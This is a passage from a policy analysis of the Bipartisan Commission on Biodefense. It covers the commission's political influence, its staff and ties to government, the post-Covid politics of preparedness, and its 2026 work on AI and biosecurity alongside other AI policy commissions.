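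Tama uses the same argument to answer the charge that commissions recycle other people's ideas. He agrees that most of their recommendations have been proposed before, but argues that a commission can still help by giving an old idea "a veneer of bipartisan credibility". Experts had suggested a single head of national intelligence for decades before the September 11 commission endorsed the idea and Congress created the post. By this standard, the biodefense panel's work on the national strategy counts as a normal success, even though auditors and earlier commissions had complained about the same gap.

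Before he became the panel's co-chair, Joe Lieberman had seen a bipartisan proposal be ignored and later adopted. In January 2001, a commission led by former senators Gary Hart, a Democrat, and Warren Rudman, a Republican, warned of a direct attack on the United States and proposed a homeland security agency. Few people paid attention. After the attacks that September, Lieberman called Hart and Rudman to testify before his committee and introduced a bill based on their proposal. The Department of Homeland Security was signed into law in November 2002, and Tom Ridge, the panel's other founding co-chair, became its first secretary. Both men therefore knew from experience that a proposal that fails at first can pass later. This is probably the best argument for a standing body, since Hart and Rudman needed a senator to remember their report.

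### What endorsements do to public opinion

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of party, which studies of real commissions can't do. Researchers describe the same policy to everyone but randomly vary who they say supports it. A source cue is information about who endorses a proposal that people use to judge the proposal.

In 2014 Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook published an experiment on party endorsements of an American energy law. They told some participants that one party supported the law, others that both parties did, and others that some members of each party did. Participants tended to follow their own party, even when told that both parties supported the law, perhaps because they noticed only that their own side was in favour. This tendency was weaker when participants were told that only some members of each party supported the law, or when they were asked to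 form an accurate opinion that they would have to justify.

The biodefense commission most resembles the case in which some members of each party support a law, because ten former officials do not represent their parties as a whole. If the result carries over, their endorsement would make people less likely to judge a proposal by party and more likely to judge it on its content. That would be useful, but it is a smaller effect than winning support, and it would do little for a weak proposal.

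Alexandra Flores and colleagues (2022) ran a larger experiment on Covid-19 policies, with 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. In every country, liberals and conservatives preferred a policy when politicians on their own side proposed it. Policies from coalitions of both sides or from nonpartisan experts had broader support. The researchers found the same pattern when they asked Americans about sharing vaccines internationally in another experiment.

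If scientists can win broad support by themselves, as the result for experts suggests, there is less reason to put politicians at the front of the commission and list most of the scientists separately. But Republicans' confidence in scientists has fallen since early in the pandemic. Pew Research Center surveys found that 85 per cent of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, but only 66 per cent did in October 2024, compared with 88 per cent of Democrats. A Republican politician may now be able to reach people whom a scientist can't.

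It matters which Republican gives the advice, though. Sophia Pink and colleagues (2021) showed endorsements of Covid-19 vaccines to 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans. Those who saw endorsements from Republican leaders, including Trump, reported about 6 per cent stronger intentions to get vaccinated than a control group, and 7 per cent stronger than those who saw endorsements from Democrats. In an earlier experiment, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) found that many Republicans would support either a liberal or a conservative policy once they learned that Trump favoured it. Neither experiment tested a Republican who had broken with Trump, so it would be unwise to assume that Ridge or Fred Upton would have a similar effect.

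More recent work has focused more on hostility between the parties than on specific policies. In 2024 Jan Voelkel and colleagues published tests of 25 short treatments on more than 32,000 Americans. One used an advertisement in which the rival candidates for governor of Utah appeared together and promised to respect the election result. Nearly all the treatments made people less hostile to the other party. A joint appearance can therefore reduce hostility, but this is weak evidence on whether it would win votes for a larger vaccine stockpile.

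These experiments provide little evidence about legislators, because none of the participants were legislators. A survey participant reads two sentences about an unfamiliar policy and has little except the party label to judge it by. A committee chairman can consult staff, lobbyists and party leaders, and may have known the endorser for 20 years. His vote is also public, and he may have to defend his seat against a primary challenger who treats any cooperation with Democrats as betrayal.

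The experiments also measure a different outcome, which is approval of a policy that participants have just read about. Most biodefense proposals fail because nobody in Congress has time for them. Few voters have an opinion on who should run a bioforensics laboratory, or would recognise Jim Greenwood's name. The commission needs a staff member to open the report and a chairman to schedule a hearing. Respect among insiders might be enough to achieve this without any change in public opinion, which might not help even if it shifted a lot.

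Tama's interviews come closer to the right population. Advisers to Obama's 2008 presidential campaign told him they had deliberately based their plan for leaving Iraq on the report of the Iraq Study Group, a panel of five Republicans and five Democrats. President Bush had rejected the panel's main proposals. Obama was a young Democrat who needed to look serious about national security, and a plan endorsed by James Baker, the panel's Republican co-chair, could help him do that. One reviewer, Glenn Hastedt, thought Tama was stretching his case by counting this as influence, since neither Bush nor Congress had adopted most of the plan. But the episode does show a politician choosing advice partly for its bipartisan label.

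### Commissions with more official backing

If political cover matters most, an official commission might provide more of it than a private one. Congress created three recent commissions on related subjects by statute, and two of them included serving legislators.

| Commission | Origin | Serving members of Congress | After the main report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham–Talent, on weapons of mass destruction | Act of Congress, 2007 | None | Private centre led by the former chairs |
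| Cyberspace Solarium | Act of Congress, 2018 | 4 of 14 | Successor project at a think tank |
| Emerging biotechnology | Act of Congress, 2021 | 4 of 12 | Members introduce bills |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | Private, 2014 | None | The same body continues |

#### Graham–Talent

The Graham–Talent commission is the closest to the biodefense commission in subject. Bob Graham, a Democrat, and Jim Talent, a Republican, were both former senators. In December 2008 they warned that terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear. In 2009 Lieberman, by then an independent who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, and Susan Collins, its senior Republican, put many of the commission's recommendations into a bill. The committee approved it, but the full Senate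 never passed it.

The commission had official status, respected leaders from both parties and supporters on the relevant committee, but it still couldn't get its main bill through one chamber. In January 2010 it gave the government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. Graham and Talent continued their work through a private nonprofit, the WMD Center, which published another critical report card in 2011. The centre appears to have stopped publishing before the biodefense panel first met in 2014. Having two former senators from opposite parties was evidently not enough to keep the centre going. The biodefense commission's large, steady grants may explain more of its survival than its membership does.

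#### Cyberspace Solarium

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's co-chairs were both serving members of Congress: Senator Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican. The other members were two more legislators, four executive branch officials and six people from outside government. *Recipe for Success* (2025) explains in useful detail how the commission got things done. It comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank that houses the commission's successor, so the think tank is partly describing its own people.

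Staff drafted more than 250 pages of legislation, covering 54 of the 82 recommendations, so that a member of Congress could use the text immediately. King sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Jim Langevin, another commissioner, chaired a subcommittee of its House counterpart. Those committees write the defense authorization act, which passes every year with votes from both parties. The act for fiscal 2021 included 22 of the commission's provisions, nine months after its report. Mark Montgomery, the executive director, also credited luck, because the pandemic had disrupted ordinary lobbying and committees looking for material found the commission's drafts ready.

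Including executive branch officials in the Solarium also helped because they argued about the recommendations from the beginning. Departments usually see a commission's report only when it comes out, and may take months to respond. One adviser told FDD that the officials took part because they feared Congress would otherwise pass laws they disliked, a threat that former officials at a think tank can't make.

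By FDD's count, the government had at least partly implemented 58 per cent of the 82 Solarium recommendations within two years. Tama and Kirchhoff found a rate of 48 per cent for commissions formed without a crisis, but they counted only each report's most prominent proposals, so the ten-point difference can't be treated as the effect of having legislators on the panel.

Serving legislators had also made up two-thirds of the divided fiscal commission. The Solarium probably avoided a similar split because the parties had few established positions on cybersecurity, whereas they had already taken sides on taxes and pensions. Montgomery described the Solarium's congressional members as known moderates, and one team leader told FDD that people had arrived without fixed ideas about the answer. Seating serving legislators therefore seems to work best on subjects on which the parties have not yet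 taken sides.

Some of the gains have been lost. FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) says that about 35 per cent of the 82 recommendations are fully implemented, down from 48 per cent a year earlier, a fall from roughly 39 to 29. Thirteen days earlier, FDD had claimed in the *Recipe* memo that three-quarters had been implemented, which is close to the annual report's total only if it includes those nearing implementation. The annual report is more believable, because FDD had no obvious reason to make its own project look less successful.

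Nextgov's *US cyber policy goals have regressed during Trump 2.0 in ‘unprecedented setback,’* (2025) connects the decline to cuts in the federal cyber workforce. The administration wanted a smaller government, and cyber offices lost staff along with other offices. The parties had not reversed their views on cybersecurity. A bipartisan commission can help settle a policy argument and still see its work undone by a decision made for unrelated reasons.

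The Solarium's personal advantage also shrank as its legislators left Congress. Langevin and Ben Sasse, a Republican senator, left in January 2023 and Gallagher left in 2024, so King is the only one of the four still there. A commission that relies on serving members has to replace those who leave to keep its access, while a commission of former officials has less access but can keep the same people for a decade.

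#### Emerging biotechnology

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology follows much the same model. Its chair, Todd Young, is a Republican senator, and its members include Alex Padilla, a Democratic senator, and one House member from each party. It published its main report in April 2025. Members introduced a bill that month to coordinate federal work on biotechnology, and they were still introducing bills in September 2026. The biodefense commission must find a legislator outside its membership each time it wants a bill introduced.

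The biotechnology commission also has an easier political message, since much of its case is about competing with China and supporting an American industry. The biodefense commission has to ask for hospital planning, disease surveillance and stockpiles that the country may never use. Any difference in their results would be partly due to this difference in subject.

### Preparedness after Covid-19

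The best test of lasting credibility is whether both parties keep supporting a cause after it becomes controversial. Before 2020, biodefense was easy for both parties to support. Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act in 2006 and renewed it in 2013 and 2019. The act organises federal preparations for health emergencies, including the national medical stockpile, grants to hospitals and states, and the agency that buys medical countermeasures. In January 2019 the House passed a version of the 2019 renewal by 401 votes to 17.

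The two parties kept cooperating after the pandemic began. In March 2022 the Senate health committee voted 20 to 2 to approve the PREVENT Pandemics Act, written by Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican who had spoken to the biodefense panel in its first year. Congress passed most of the bill that December as part of a large spending law, which created a pandemic preparedness office in the White House.

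The final version left out one of the bill's best-known provisions, an independent national inquiry into Covid-19 modelled on the September 11 commission. By Tama's theory, such a body should have been well received, since the disaster was enormous and both parties claimed to want answers. But an inquiry would have had to judge Trump, Biden, state governors, school closures and the origin of the virus, and politicians accept a bipartisan verdict more readily when they don't expect it to condemn them. A private group of 34 experts, led by Philip Zelikow, who had directed the September 11 commission's staff, published its own account in 2023, but Congress took little notice of it.

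The preparedness act came up for renewal in the same year. The Senate health committee approved a renewal in July with votes from both parties, but the House Energy and Commerce Committee split along party lines. Democrats wanted the bill to include measures against drug shortages, and Republicans preferred to address shortages separately. Anna Eshoo, who helped write the original act and is now a commissioner, was among the Democrats who objected.

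Many provisions of the act expired on September 30, 2023. Much of the work continued, because Congress can fund programmes whose authorization has expired, and it extended some emergency powers for short periods. But the programme that rewarded companies for developing certain medical countermeasures lapsed, and agencies lost the regular review that comes with each renewal. In December 2024, negotiators from both parties included a renewal in a year-end spending bill. Elon Musk and President-elect Trump attacked the bill for its size and cost, and Republican leaders replaced it with a shorter one without the renewal. Congress had still not passed a full renewal by the end of 2025.

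The first attempt to renew the act failed over drug shortages and the second over a spending bill more than a thousand pages long, so the lapse doesn't prove that either party had turned against preparedness. But the support that had produced 401 votes in 2019 was no longer enough to keep unrelated disputes from blocking its renewal. Some of the people best able to repair the agreement, including Susan Brooks, Upton and Burr, had also left Congress by then. Brooks and Upton joined the commission with a reputation for working with Democrats, just as such cooperation was becoming less common on the House committee where they had served.

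The sharper division is over vaccines and public health agencies. Trump's first administration paid for the rapid development of Covid-19 vaccines. In August 2025, his second administration cancelled nearly $500 million worth of projects, 22 in all, on mRNA vaccines, the technology used in two of the most common Covid-19 vaccines. Since 2015, the biodefense commission has called for vaccine technologies that scientists can adapt quickly to a new disease, and mRNA is the best-known example. Its Republican members evidently could not make that advice acceptable to the health secretary in a Republican administration, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had long campaigned against vaccines.

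The parties remain closer on weapons and laboratories. In May 2025 Trump ordered tighter control of dangerous research on pathogens, and that September he told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty banning biological weapons. Gerald Parker, a former ex officio member of the commission, took charge of biosecurity on the National Security Council staff early in 2025, but resigned in July. The administration also left the pandemic office Congress created in 2022 largely unstaffed. A Republican who wants to act on biological threats can still justify it by pointing to terrorists, China and unsafe laboratories, but the commission has always argued that the same hospitals, health departments and vaccines are needed whatever the source of an outbreak.

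## Does the commission train experts?

The commission trains very few people. Its staff lists name only a handful of employees, most of whom already worked on biodefense when they arrived, and its members had held senior posts before they joined. An organisation can also build a country's expertise by lending its standing to people who already know the subject, so that officials listen to them, or by keeping former officials working on the subject until they return to government. The commission does both of these more than it trains people, although many of its people already had plenty of standing.

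### A staff of three to five

The table lists everyone named as staff in three of the commission's reports except Robert Kadlec, the founding staff director, who left before the first of them came out.

| Name | October 2015 | March 2021 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha George | Co-director | Executive director | Executive director |
| Ellen Carlin | Co-director | | |
| Patricia de la Sota | Staff assistant | Operations manager | Operations manager |
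| Stephanie Marks | Intern | | |
| Robert Bradley | | Policy associate | Policy principal |
| John O'Brien | | Research associate | Research principal |
| Ambika Bumb | | | Deputy executive director |

The staff has grown much more slowly than the grants. The commission had only two more employees in 2024 than in 2015, not counting the intern.

The commission gave George a more prominent job, but she already knew the field, having worked on biological threats for about 15 years before the panel began. Her curriculum vitae, *Asha Mariam George, DrPH* (2025), shows that she ran bioterrorism programmes for the association of state public health laboratories from 1999 to 2001, then managed biological grants at the Nuclear Threat Initiative. From 2007 to 2011 she was on the staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. She had also been an Army intelligence officer in the 1991 Gulf War.

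Carlin, a veterinarian, also came from the House Homeland Security Committee, where she spent several years as senior staff for the chairman, according to *Ellen P. Carlin, DVM*, a speaker biography from the biotechnology trade association BIO. George had worked there while Democrats controlled the House, and every chairman from 2011 until the panel began was a Republican. So the panel's staff, like its co-chairs, probably began as a pair from opposite parties. After Carlin left, the commission kept two co-chairs but moved to a single executive director. HSToday says George took that job in January 2018, but her curriculum vitae gives 2014.

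After leaving the commission, Carlin did more teaching than it does. She ran a master's programme in infectious disease at Georgetown University, according to Think Global Health's *Ellen P. Carlin*. She is now a vice president at Pathway Policy Group, a consultancy for clients in human and animal health.

Bradley and O'Brien are the best evidence that people learn on the job at the commission. Both started in junior posts and rose, and O'Brien is now associate director for research. In 2025 they wrote a forecast of biological threats with George for a trade publication. Neither was a beginner when he joined, though. Bradley had apparently worked for a Senate committee. O'Brien had a master's degree in dangerous pathogens, had done laboratory research on detecting viruses, and had contributed to an international index of health security, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's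 *John T. O'Brien, MS*. He had also worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studying what artificial intelligence could mean for biosecurity.

This is an apprenticeship for two people over at least five years. Part of O'Brien's training also comes from the doctorate he is doing at Oxford on the evolution of viruses.

When the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has advertised senior jobs, it has sought people who already had the skills. In its *Position Description Director of Policy Research* (2021), it asked for someone who could lead projects and turn policy ideas into legislative proposals. In a later notice on its website, it sought a deputy director who would be a "substantive expert" and could take over in George's absence. An office of four or five people that publishes long reports and briefs Congress has little time to train beginners.

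### Teaching interns and congressional aides

The commission now takes interns through the Young Global Professionals programme of its host, the Atlantic Council. For autumn 2026 the council offered $18.50 an hour for at least four days a week in its Washington office. Applicants had to be in at least their third year of university. Interns help research and draft reports, write talking points, summarise hearings, run events, post on social media, and help staff take the commission's recommendations to Congress.

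A student could learn a good deal from this about how a think tank influences policy, but the advertisement describes a job, with no course of study and no mention of what happens afterwards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), by contrast, takes student interns three times a year and includes structured professional development in the internship. NTI reports that some former interns have returned as full-time staff.

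George's talks to congressional aides are closer to a class. She gave one called "Biodefense 101" to House and Senate staff in 2019 and 2025, and one in 2023 on the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which was due for renewal that year. She gave all three in the first year of a new Congress, when many aides are new to their subjects.

A single talk can't make anyone an expert, but it may be the most useful teaching the commission does. An aide who covers health and three or four other subjects may never have heard of the agency that buys medical countermeasures, and will soon have to advise a member on its budget. No public record shows how many aides came, or whether or how they used what they learned. The commission's podcast about biological threats in popular culture and its graphic novel on germ warfare are for a general audience.

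### Fellowships built to train

Other organisations in the field run programmes mainly for training. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has offered its Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship since 2012. It takes about 30 people a year, mostly early or mid-career. Fellows keep their jobs and, over roughly a year, attend workshops, meet officials and researchers, and get to know one another. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington research group, runs a smaller part-time fellowship on ending biological weapons programmes, whose fellows study with experienced practitioners.

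These programmes train more people than the commission does. The commission's three staff lists name three people in junior policy or research posts, including the 2015 intern, while Johns Hopkins takes about ten times as many fellows in one year. But a junior employee of the commission gets far more practice, since the work is full time and lasts for years. In July 2022, for example, the commission sent Bradley to present its report on universities and threats to agriculture. Few part-time fellows would have a finished report to present or the backing of two former cabinet secretaries.

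The commission's main funder, Open Philanthropy, pays for training separately, presumably because it sees the two as serving different purposes. The same list of grants that includes the commission's $4.6 million for 2025 shows $6.53 million to the Council on Strategic Risks for fellowships, policy work and general operations. Another grant, for the Council's 2024 fellowship alone, was $141,222. Open Philanthropy gives the commission about that much every three weeks at its current rate of support. The fellowship may have had other income, so the grant may not be its full cost, but it suggests that part-time training is cheap compared with a commission of former officials.

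Neither fellowship is designed to balance Republicans and Democrats. Johns Hopkins looks for a mix of professions, with fellows from government, companies, universities and nonprofits, and it accepts people from outside the United States, for whom American party labels mean little. This makes sense for a technical programme. But a class drawn largely from universities and public health could easily include few Republicans without anyone intending it, and the organisers would not know unless they asked.

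The effect of either fellowship is hard to measure. Many of the Johns Hopkins fellows work in government, but some already did when they applied, and competitive programmes choose people who are likely to do well anyway. A fair test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, but neither organisation appears to have published such a comparison.

### Does the commission lend people standing?

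George's appearances before Congress are the clearest sign that the commission gives its staff standing they would not have on their own. Her CV lists no testimony before 2019. By 2023 she had testified five times as executive director, and a House subcommittee called her again in September 2025.

| Year | Committee | Party in control |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | House Homeland Security | Democrats |
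| 2019 | House Oversight and Reform | Democrats |
| 2020 | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Republicans |
| 2022 | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Democrats |
| 2023 | House Energy and Commerce | Republicans |
| 2025 | House Homeland Security | Republicans |

Three of the six invitations came when Republicans were in control and three when Democrats were, which is impressive because George's political background is Democratic. She spent years on the House committee under the Democrats and served on the Biden transition team that reviewed the Department of Homeland Security in 2020 and 2021. A Republican chairman could have used either fact as a reason to call someone else, but the commission's name and the Republicans on its masthead probably made that less likely.

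Some of the invitations have simpler explanations. George used to work for the House Homeland Security Committee, as she reminded it in October 2019, and committees needed far more witnesses on pandemics after Covid-19 arrived. But two of the hearings took place before the pandemic, and she had never worked for the oversight committee or for Energy and Commerce.

She has also gained several advisory posts since taking charge. In 2019 she joined the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* board that sets the Doomsday Clock, and in 2024 she became chair of a bioscience review board at Sandia National Laboratories and co-chair of a National Academies forum on preparing for disasters. She had sat on government working groups before 2014, but had not led bodies of this kind. Her own work surely earned her some of these appointments, and we can't separate its effect from that of her title.

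The effect should be greatest for junior staff, who have less reputation of their own, and smallest for commissioners. Tom Ridge could get a meeting with most members of Congress without the commission, and he adds more to its standing than it adds to his.

### Moves in and out of government

Five people account for most of the commission's traffic with the executive branch. All of them had held senior government posts before they joined.

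| Person | Senior post before joining | Role on the commission | Executive branch posts since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Kadlec | White House biodefense adviser under Bush | Founding staff director, until 2015 | Assistant secretary of health, 2017–2021, and assistant secretary of war, by March 2026, both under Trump |
| Lisa Monaco | White House homeland security adviser under Obama | Commissioner, until early 2021 at the latest | Deputy attorney general under Biden, 2021–2025 |
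| Ken Wainstein | White House homeland security adviser under Bush | Commissioner, 2014–2022 and since March 2025 | Under secretary of homeland security under Biden, 2022–2025 |
| Gerald Parker | Commander of the Army's infectious disease institute | Ex officio member, from 2015 at the latest until after May 2024 | Health department adviser, 2020–2021, and White House senior director, 2025, both under Trump |
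| Raj Panjabi | White House senior director for biodefense under Biden | Ex officio member by May 2024, commissioner since February 2026 | None so far |

Kadlec's account of his career suggests that the panel did little to develop his expertise. Before his Senate confirmation hearing in November 2025, the committee asked what qualified him for the Pentagon job. In *Advance Policy Questions for Robert P. Kadlec*, he described 41 years of public service, including his time as a flight surgeon with special operations forces, weapons inspections for the United Nations, two periods in the Bush White House, and the Covid-19 vaccine programme that he helped to conceive. He did not mention the panel. Given the question, he had reason to focus on government work, but he would probably have mentioned founding the panel if it had been a turning point.

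The commission kept former officials such as Monaco and Wainstein involved between posts. Both had been chief of staff at the FBI, led the Justice Department's national security division and advised a president on homeland security, Wainstein for Bush and Monaco for Obama. Wainstein then spent more than 13 years outside government. He and Monaco both practised law in that time, so neither needed the commission for a job. It gave them a reason to keep up with biological threats, which they would rarely have encountered in a law firm.

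How much this helped the government is uncertain. As deputy attorney general, Monaco oversaw the FBI, which runs the national bioforensics centre. Wainstein's office at Homeland Security analysed threats of every kind. Biodefense was a small part of both jobs, and presidents chose Monaco and Wainstein for their records in law enforcement and intelligence. A decision that either of them made differently because of the commission would be much stronger evidence that it helped than the appointments are.

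Parker had an unusually long record with both parties. He had spent 26 years in the Army and worked for three federal departments. CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *Trump names One Health expert to lead pandemic response office* that he advised the health department's preparedness office from August 2020 to February 2021 and later chaired the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity under Biden.

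In February 2025 several news outlets reported that Trump had chosen Parker to run the White House pandemic office. Ashish Jha, who had coordinated Biden's Covid-19 response, told CBS News that Parker was "a very good choice", though he had criticised many of Trump's other picks. According to STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns, officials say*, infectious disease experts were relieved.

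Those reports were wrong about Parker's job. Think Global Health, a site published by the Council on Foreign Relations, later explained that he had joined the National Security Council as senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response, and that nobody had become head of the pandemic office. Panjabi had held nearly the same post under Biden, so two of the commission's ex officio members have done this work for presidents of opposite parties, although Panjabi joined the commission's list only after he had held the post. Parker was well regarded but had little power. His small team shrank as people left, and he resigned in July.

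Three of the twelve people who have been commissioners returned to public office after joining: Donna Shalala as a Democratic member of Congress, and Monaco and Wainstein under Biden. None of the twelve has worked for Trump. The two people who did, Kadlec and Parker, came from the commission's staff and ex officio list. Both had medical or veterinary training and long military careers, and neither was a politician who had publicly opposed Trump. So far, the staff and ex officio list have been a better source of people for Republican administrations than the Republican commissioners.

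### Influence, or a closed circle?

People who move into government can take the commission's ideas with them. Kadlec helped start a panel that asked for a national biodefense strategy, and then ran the team that coordinated one. When the Atlantic Council announced Panjabi's promotion, he said he had found the commission's work "incredibly helpful when I was at the White House". New members often praise the bodies they join, but Panjabi had held the job that many of the commission's recommendations were aimed at. Officials are also more likely to read a report if they know the people who wrote it, and to call those people when a problem comes up.

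The same links can make the commission look like a group of colleagues advising one another. Kadlec told the Senate that he had co-drafted President Bush's biodefense directive, and the panel he founded later measured the government against that directive. He was therefore well placed to know where the government had fallen short of the directive, but less likely to ask whether the directive was right.

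George, the commission's future executive director, was the main author of a 2010 House bill on weapons of mass destruction, four years before the commission existed. The bill was the counterpart of one that Joe Lieberman, a future co-chair, had introduced in the Senate the year before. From 2023 George sat on a group of outside experts who advised the intelligence office at Homeland Security while Wainstein was running it. A conservative legal organisation sued, arguing that the group was politically one-sided, and the department agreed in 2024 to disband it.

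Parker's position in early 2021 was the most awkward. He advised Kadlec's office at the health department until that February. At the end of March, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense published its review of what the government had done since 2015. The review covered that office's work on the national strategy and listed Parker as an ex officio member, giving only his name and degrees. The commission should have told readers that one of its advisers had just left an office it was judging.

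But the review described the strategy's execution as stalled and argued that the health department should never have been in charge. It mostly criticized the structure, which the commission had opposed from the beginning, and put much less blame on how Kadlec and his staff had managed it. Personal ties may therefore have affected the review's tone, but they clearly did not prevent it from reporting failure.

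Much of this overlap would exist without the commission, because few people in Washington work on biodefense. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Beth Cameron, PhD* describes a similar career built around the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research and advocacy group with no panel of commissioners. Cameron was a vice president at NTI, held senior posts at the State and Defense departments, and worked on the national biodefense strategy and the global response to Covid-19. She also held the White House biodefense post immediately before Panjabi. People at NTI move in and out of government in much the same way, and George and O'Brien both worked there too.

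Presidents would probably have hired most of the commission's people even without the commission, since they had already chosen them for similar jobs or could have done so. A government appointment for someone who first became known in the field through the commission would be better evidence of its influence. Bradley and O'Brien are the most likely candidates, and both still work for the commission.

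## What has AI policy already tried along these lines?

The commission took up AI in 2026, with a public meeting in June and a short brief in July. Other bodies have dealt with AI policy as a whole, and several share parts of the commission's design, such as a leader from each party or private funding that lets the work continue after a first report. Most of them closed soon after reporting. Those still operating focus on competition with China, belong to one party, or spend their money on elections.

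### The commission's own work on AI

The meeting took place on June 4, 2026, at the Atlantic Council's headquarters. Its agenda, *Pandora's prompt* (Atlantic Council, 2026), lists eleven speakers in four panels, with Shalala and Ridge giving the welcome. Three of the eleven worked for AI companies. Richard Johnson of OpenAI and Justin Taylor of Anthropic were the only speakers named for the first panel, on safety test results and how the companies' safeguards worked, although the agenda also listed "model evaluators." The last panel paired Lala Qadir of Microsoft with Jonas Sandbrink, an early member of the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

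Most of the other speakers the commission planned to hear came from universities, research institutes and nonprofits, not AI companies. They included Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who co-founded two organisations that work on biological safeguards, and two researchers from RAND, a large policy research institute. One of them, John Parachini, has studied why the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had so much trouble making biological weapons.

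The agenda included few critics. No speaker came from a civil liberties group, a group that campaigns against AI companies, or a developer that mainly releases open models, which anyone can download and change. RAND, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Esvelt's SecureBio have received grants from Open Philanthropy, the commission's main donor. Their staff could speak freely about OpenAI or Microsoft but were unlikely to question whether the subject deserved the commission's attention.

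A month later the commission made AI the sixteenth priority in its Apollo Program for Biodefense, a 2021 plan for technologies to defend against biological threats. According to HSToday's *Biodefense Commission Adds AI as New Technology Priority in Preparedness Effort*, it was the first addition to the original fifteen, which range from vaccines to protective equipment. Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in six areas:

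- AI systems that watch for unusual disease patterns in people, animals, plants and the environment
- AI tools for diagnosis, for finding medical countermeasures and for planning a response
- forensic tools that can distinguish natural genetic sequences from ones that AI produced or improved
- watermarks and similar methods for tracing the output of biological design software
- secure facilities for testing AI models before release, including open and specialised biological ones
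- screening of DNA manufacturers, remotely operated laboratories and other places where a digital design could become a physical organism

The list is much less specific than the commission's 2015 report because it includes no sums of money, responsible agencies or deadlines. The commission also points out that no federal rule requires AI developers to assess biological risk before they release a model, but it does not ask Congress for one. A congressional aide would have to do a lot of work to turn any of this into a bill.

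Some of the evidence is also thin. The commission defines "uplift" as the measurable increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm with an AI system's help. But it cites no study for its claim that people with modest scientific backgrounds produced much better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they could use a leading model. Someone with a better plan would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

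The commission's claim about DNA screening does have a source, a paper that Bruce Wittmann and colleagues published in *Science* in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order check each request against databases of known dangerous sequences. Wittmann's team used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and found that screening software often missed the new versions. The commission writes that each redesigned protein kept its function, but the researchers only predicted this by computer and did not make the proteins. The brief also leaves out that they worked with screening companies on a fix that caught most of the sequences most likely to work.

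The commission's most optimistic claim is that AI models built for biology work faster and more cheaply than any earlier method. To support this, it cites two OpenAI announcements about OpenAI's own biology model. It cites a third OpenAI page, published on the day of the meeting, in its argument for closer cooperation between government and industry. The claim about speed and cost may be true, but a company's account of its own product is poor support for it, especially when the company had just sent a speaker. The commission could easily have added a few references to independent tests.

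On June 3, the day before the meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and others published a letter in favour of mandatory screening and record-keeping for DNA orders. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, described it as a warning to Congress from the heads of the same three companies that spoke to the commission. NSCEB (2026), the official commission on emerging biotechnology, counted 69 signatories from AI and national security. Screening is a sensible policy with wide support among biosecurity experts, but it would put most of the new duties on companies that sell DNA and few on companies that build AI models.

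One commissioner has since gone further than the brief. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argued that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that the government needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. He published this under his own name, and it is unknown whether the five Republican commissioners agree with him.

### Bodies that dealt with AI as a whole

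The biodefense commission deals with AI only where it touches biology. These bodies had wider subjects:

| Body | Leaders | Party balance | Money | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | Eric Schmidt and Robert Work | Leaders of both parties in Congress chose most members | Public | 2018–2021 |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | Eric Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari | Advisers from both parties | Schmidt's philanthropy | Since 2021 |
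| US Chamber of Commerce AI commission | John Delaney (D) and Mike Ferguson (R) | One co-chair from each party | Business lobby | 2022–2023 |
| National AI Commission | None appointed | Ten members chosen by each party | Public | Proposed in 2023, never created |
| House task force on AI | Jay Obernolte (R) and Ted Lieu (D) | 12 Republicans, 12 Democrats | House offices | 2024 |
| House Democratic commission on AI | Five Democratic members | One party | House offices | Since December 2025 |
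| Public First | Brad Carson (D) and Chris Stewart (R) | Supports candidates from both parties | Anthropic and other donors | Since 2025 |

#### The National Security Commission on AI and its successor

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019. This is the commission for which Tama and Kirchhoff wrote their memo on what makes commissions succeed. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, had run Google. Its vice chair, Robert Work, had been deputy secretary of defense under President Obama and for the first months of the Trump administration. Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the defense and commerce secretaries chose the other three.

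Few of the members were politicians. They included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sold computing services to the government. This gave the commission more technical knowledge than a panel of former senators would have had, but also a conflict of interest at least as serious as Jim Greenwood's on the biodefense commission. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, sued the commission, and a federal judge ruled that it had to follow the laws on open records and open meetings. Those laws gave the public some protection, but they do not apply to private commissions.

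The AI commission published its final report in March 2021. It urged Congress to pay for chip factories in the United States and to double federal spending on AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Research spending never came close to that target, but Congress put a number of the commission's proposals into defense acts and passed a large program for the chip industry in 2022. Chip companies, the Pentagon and many legislators had also wanted that program, so it's difficult to say how much the commission contributed.

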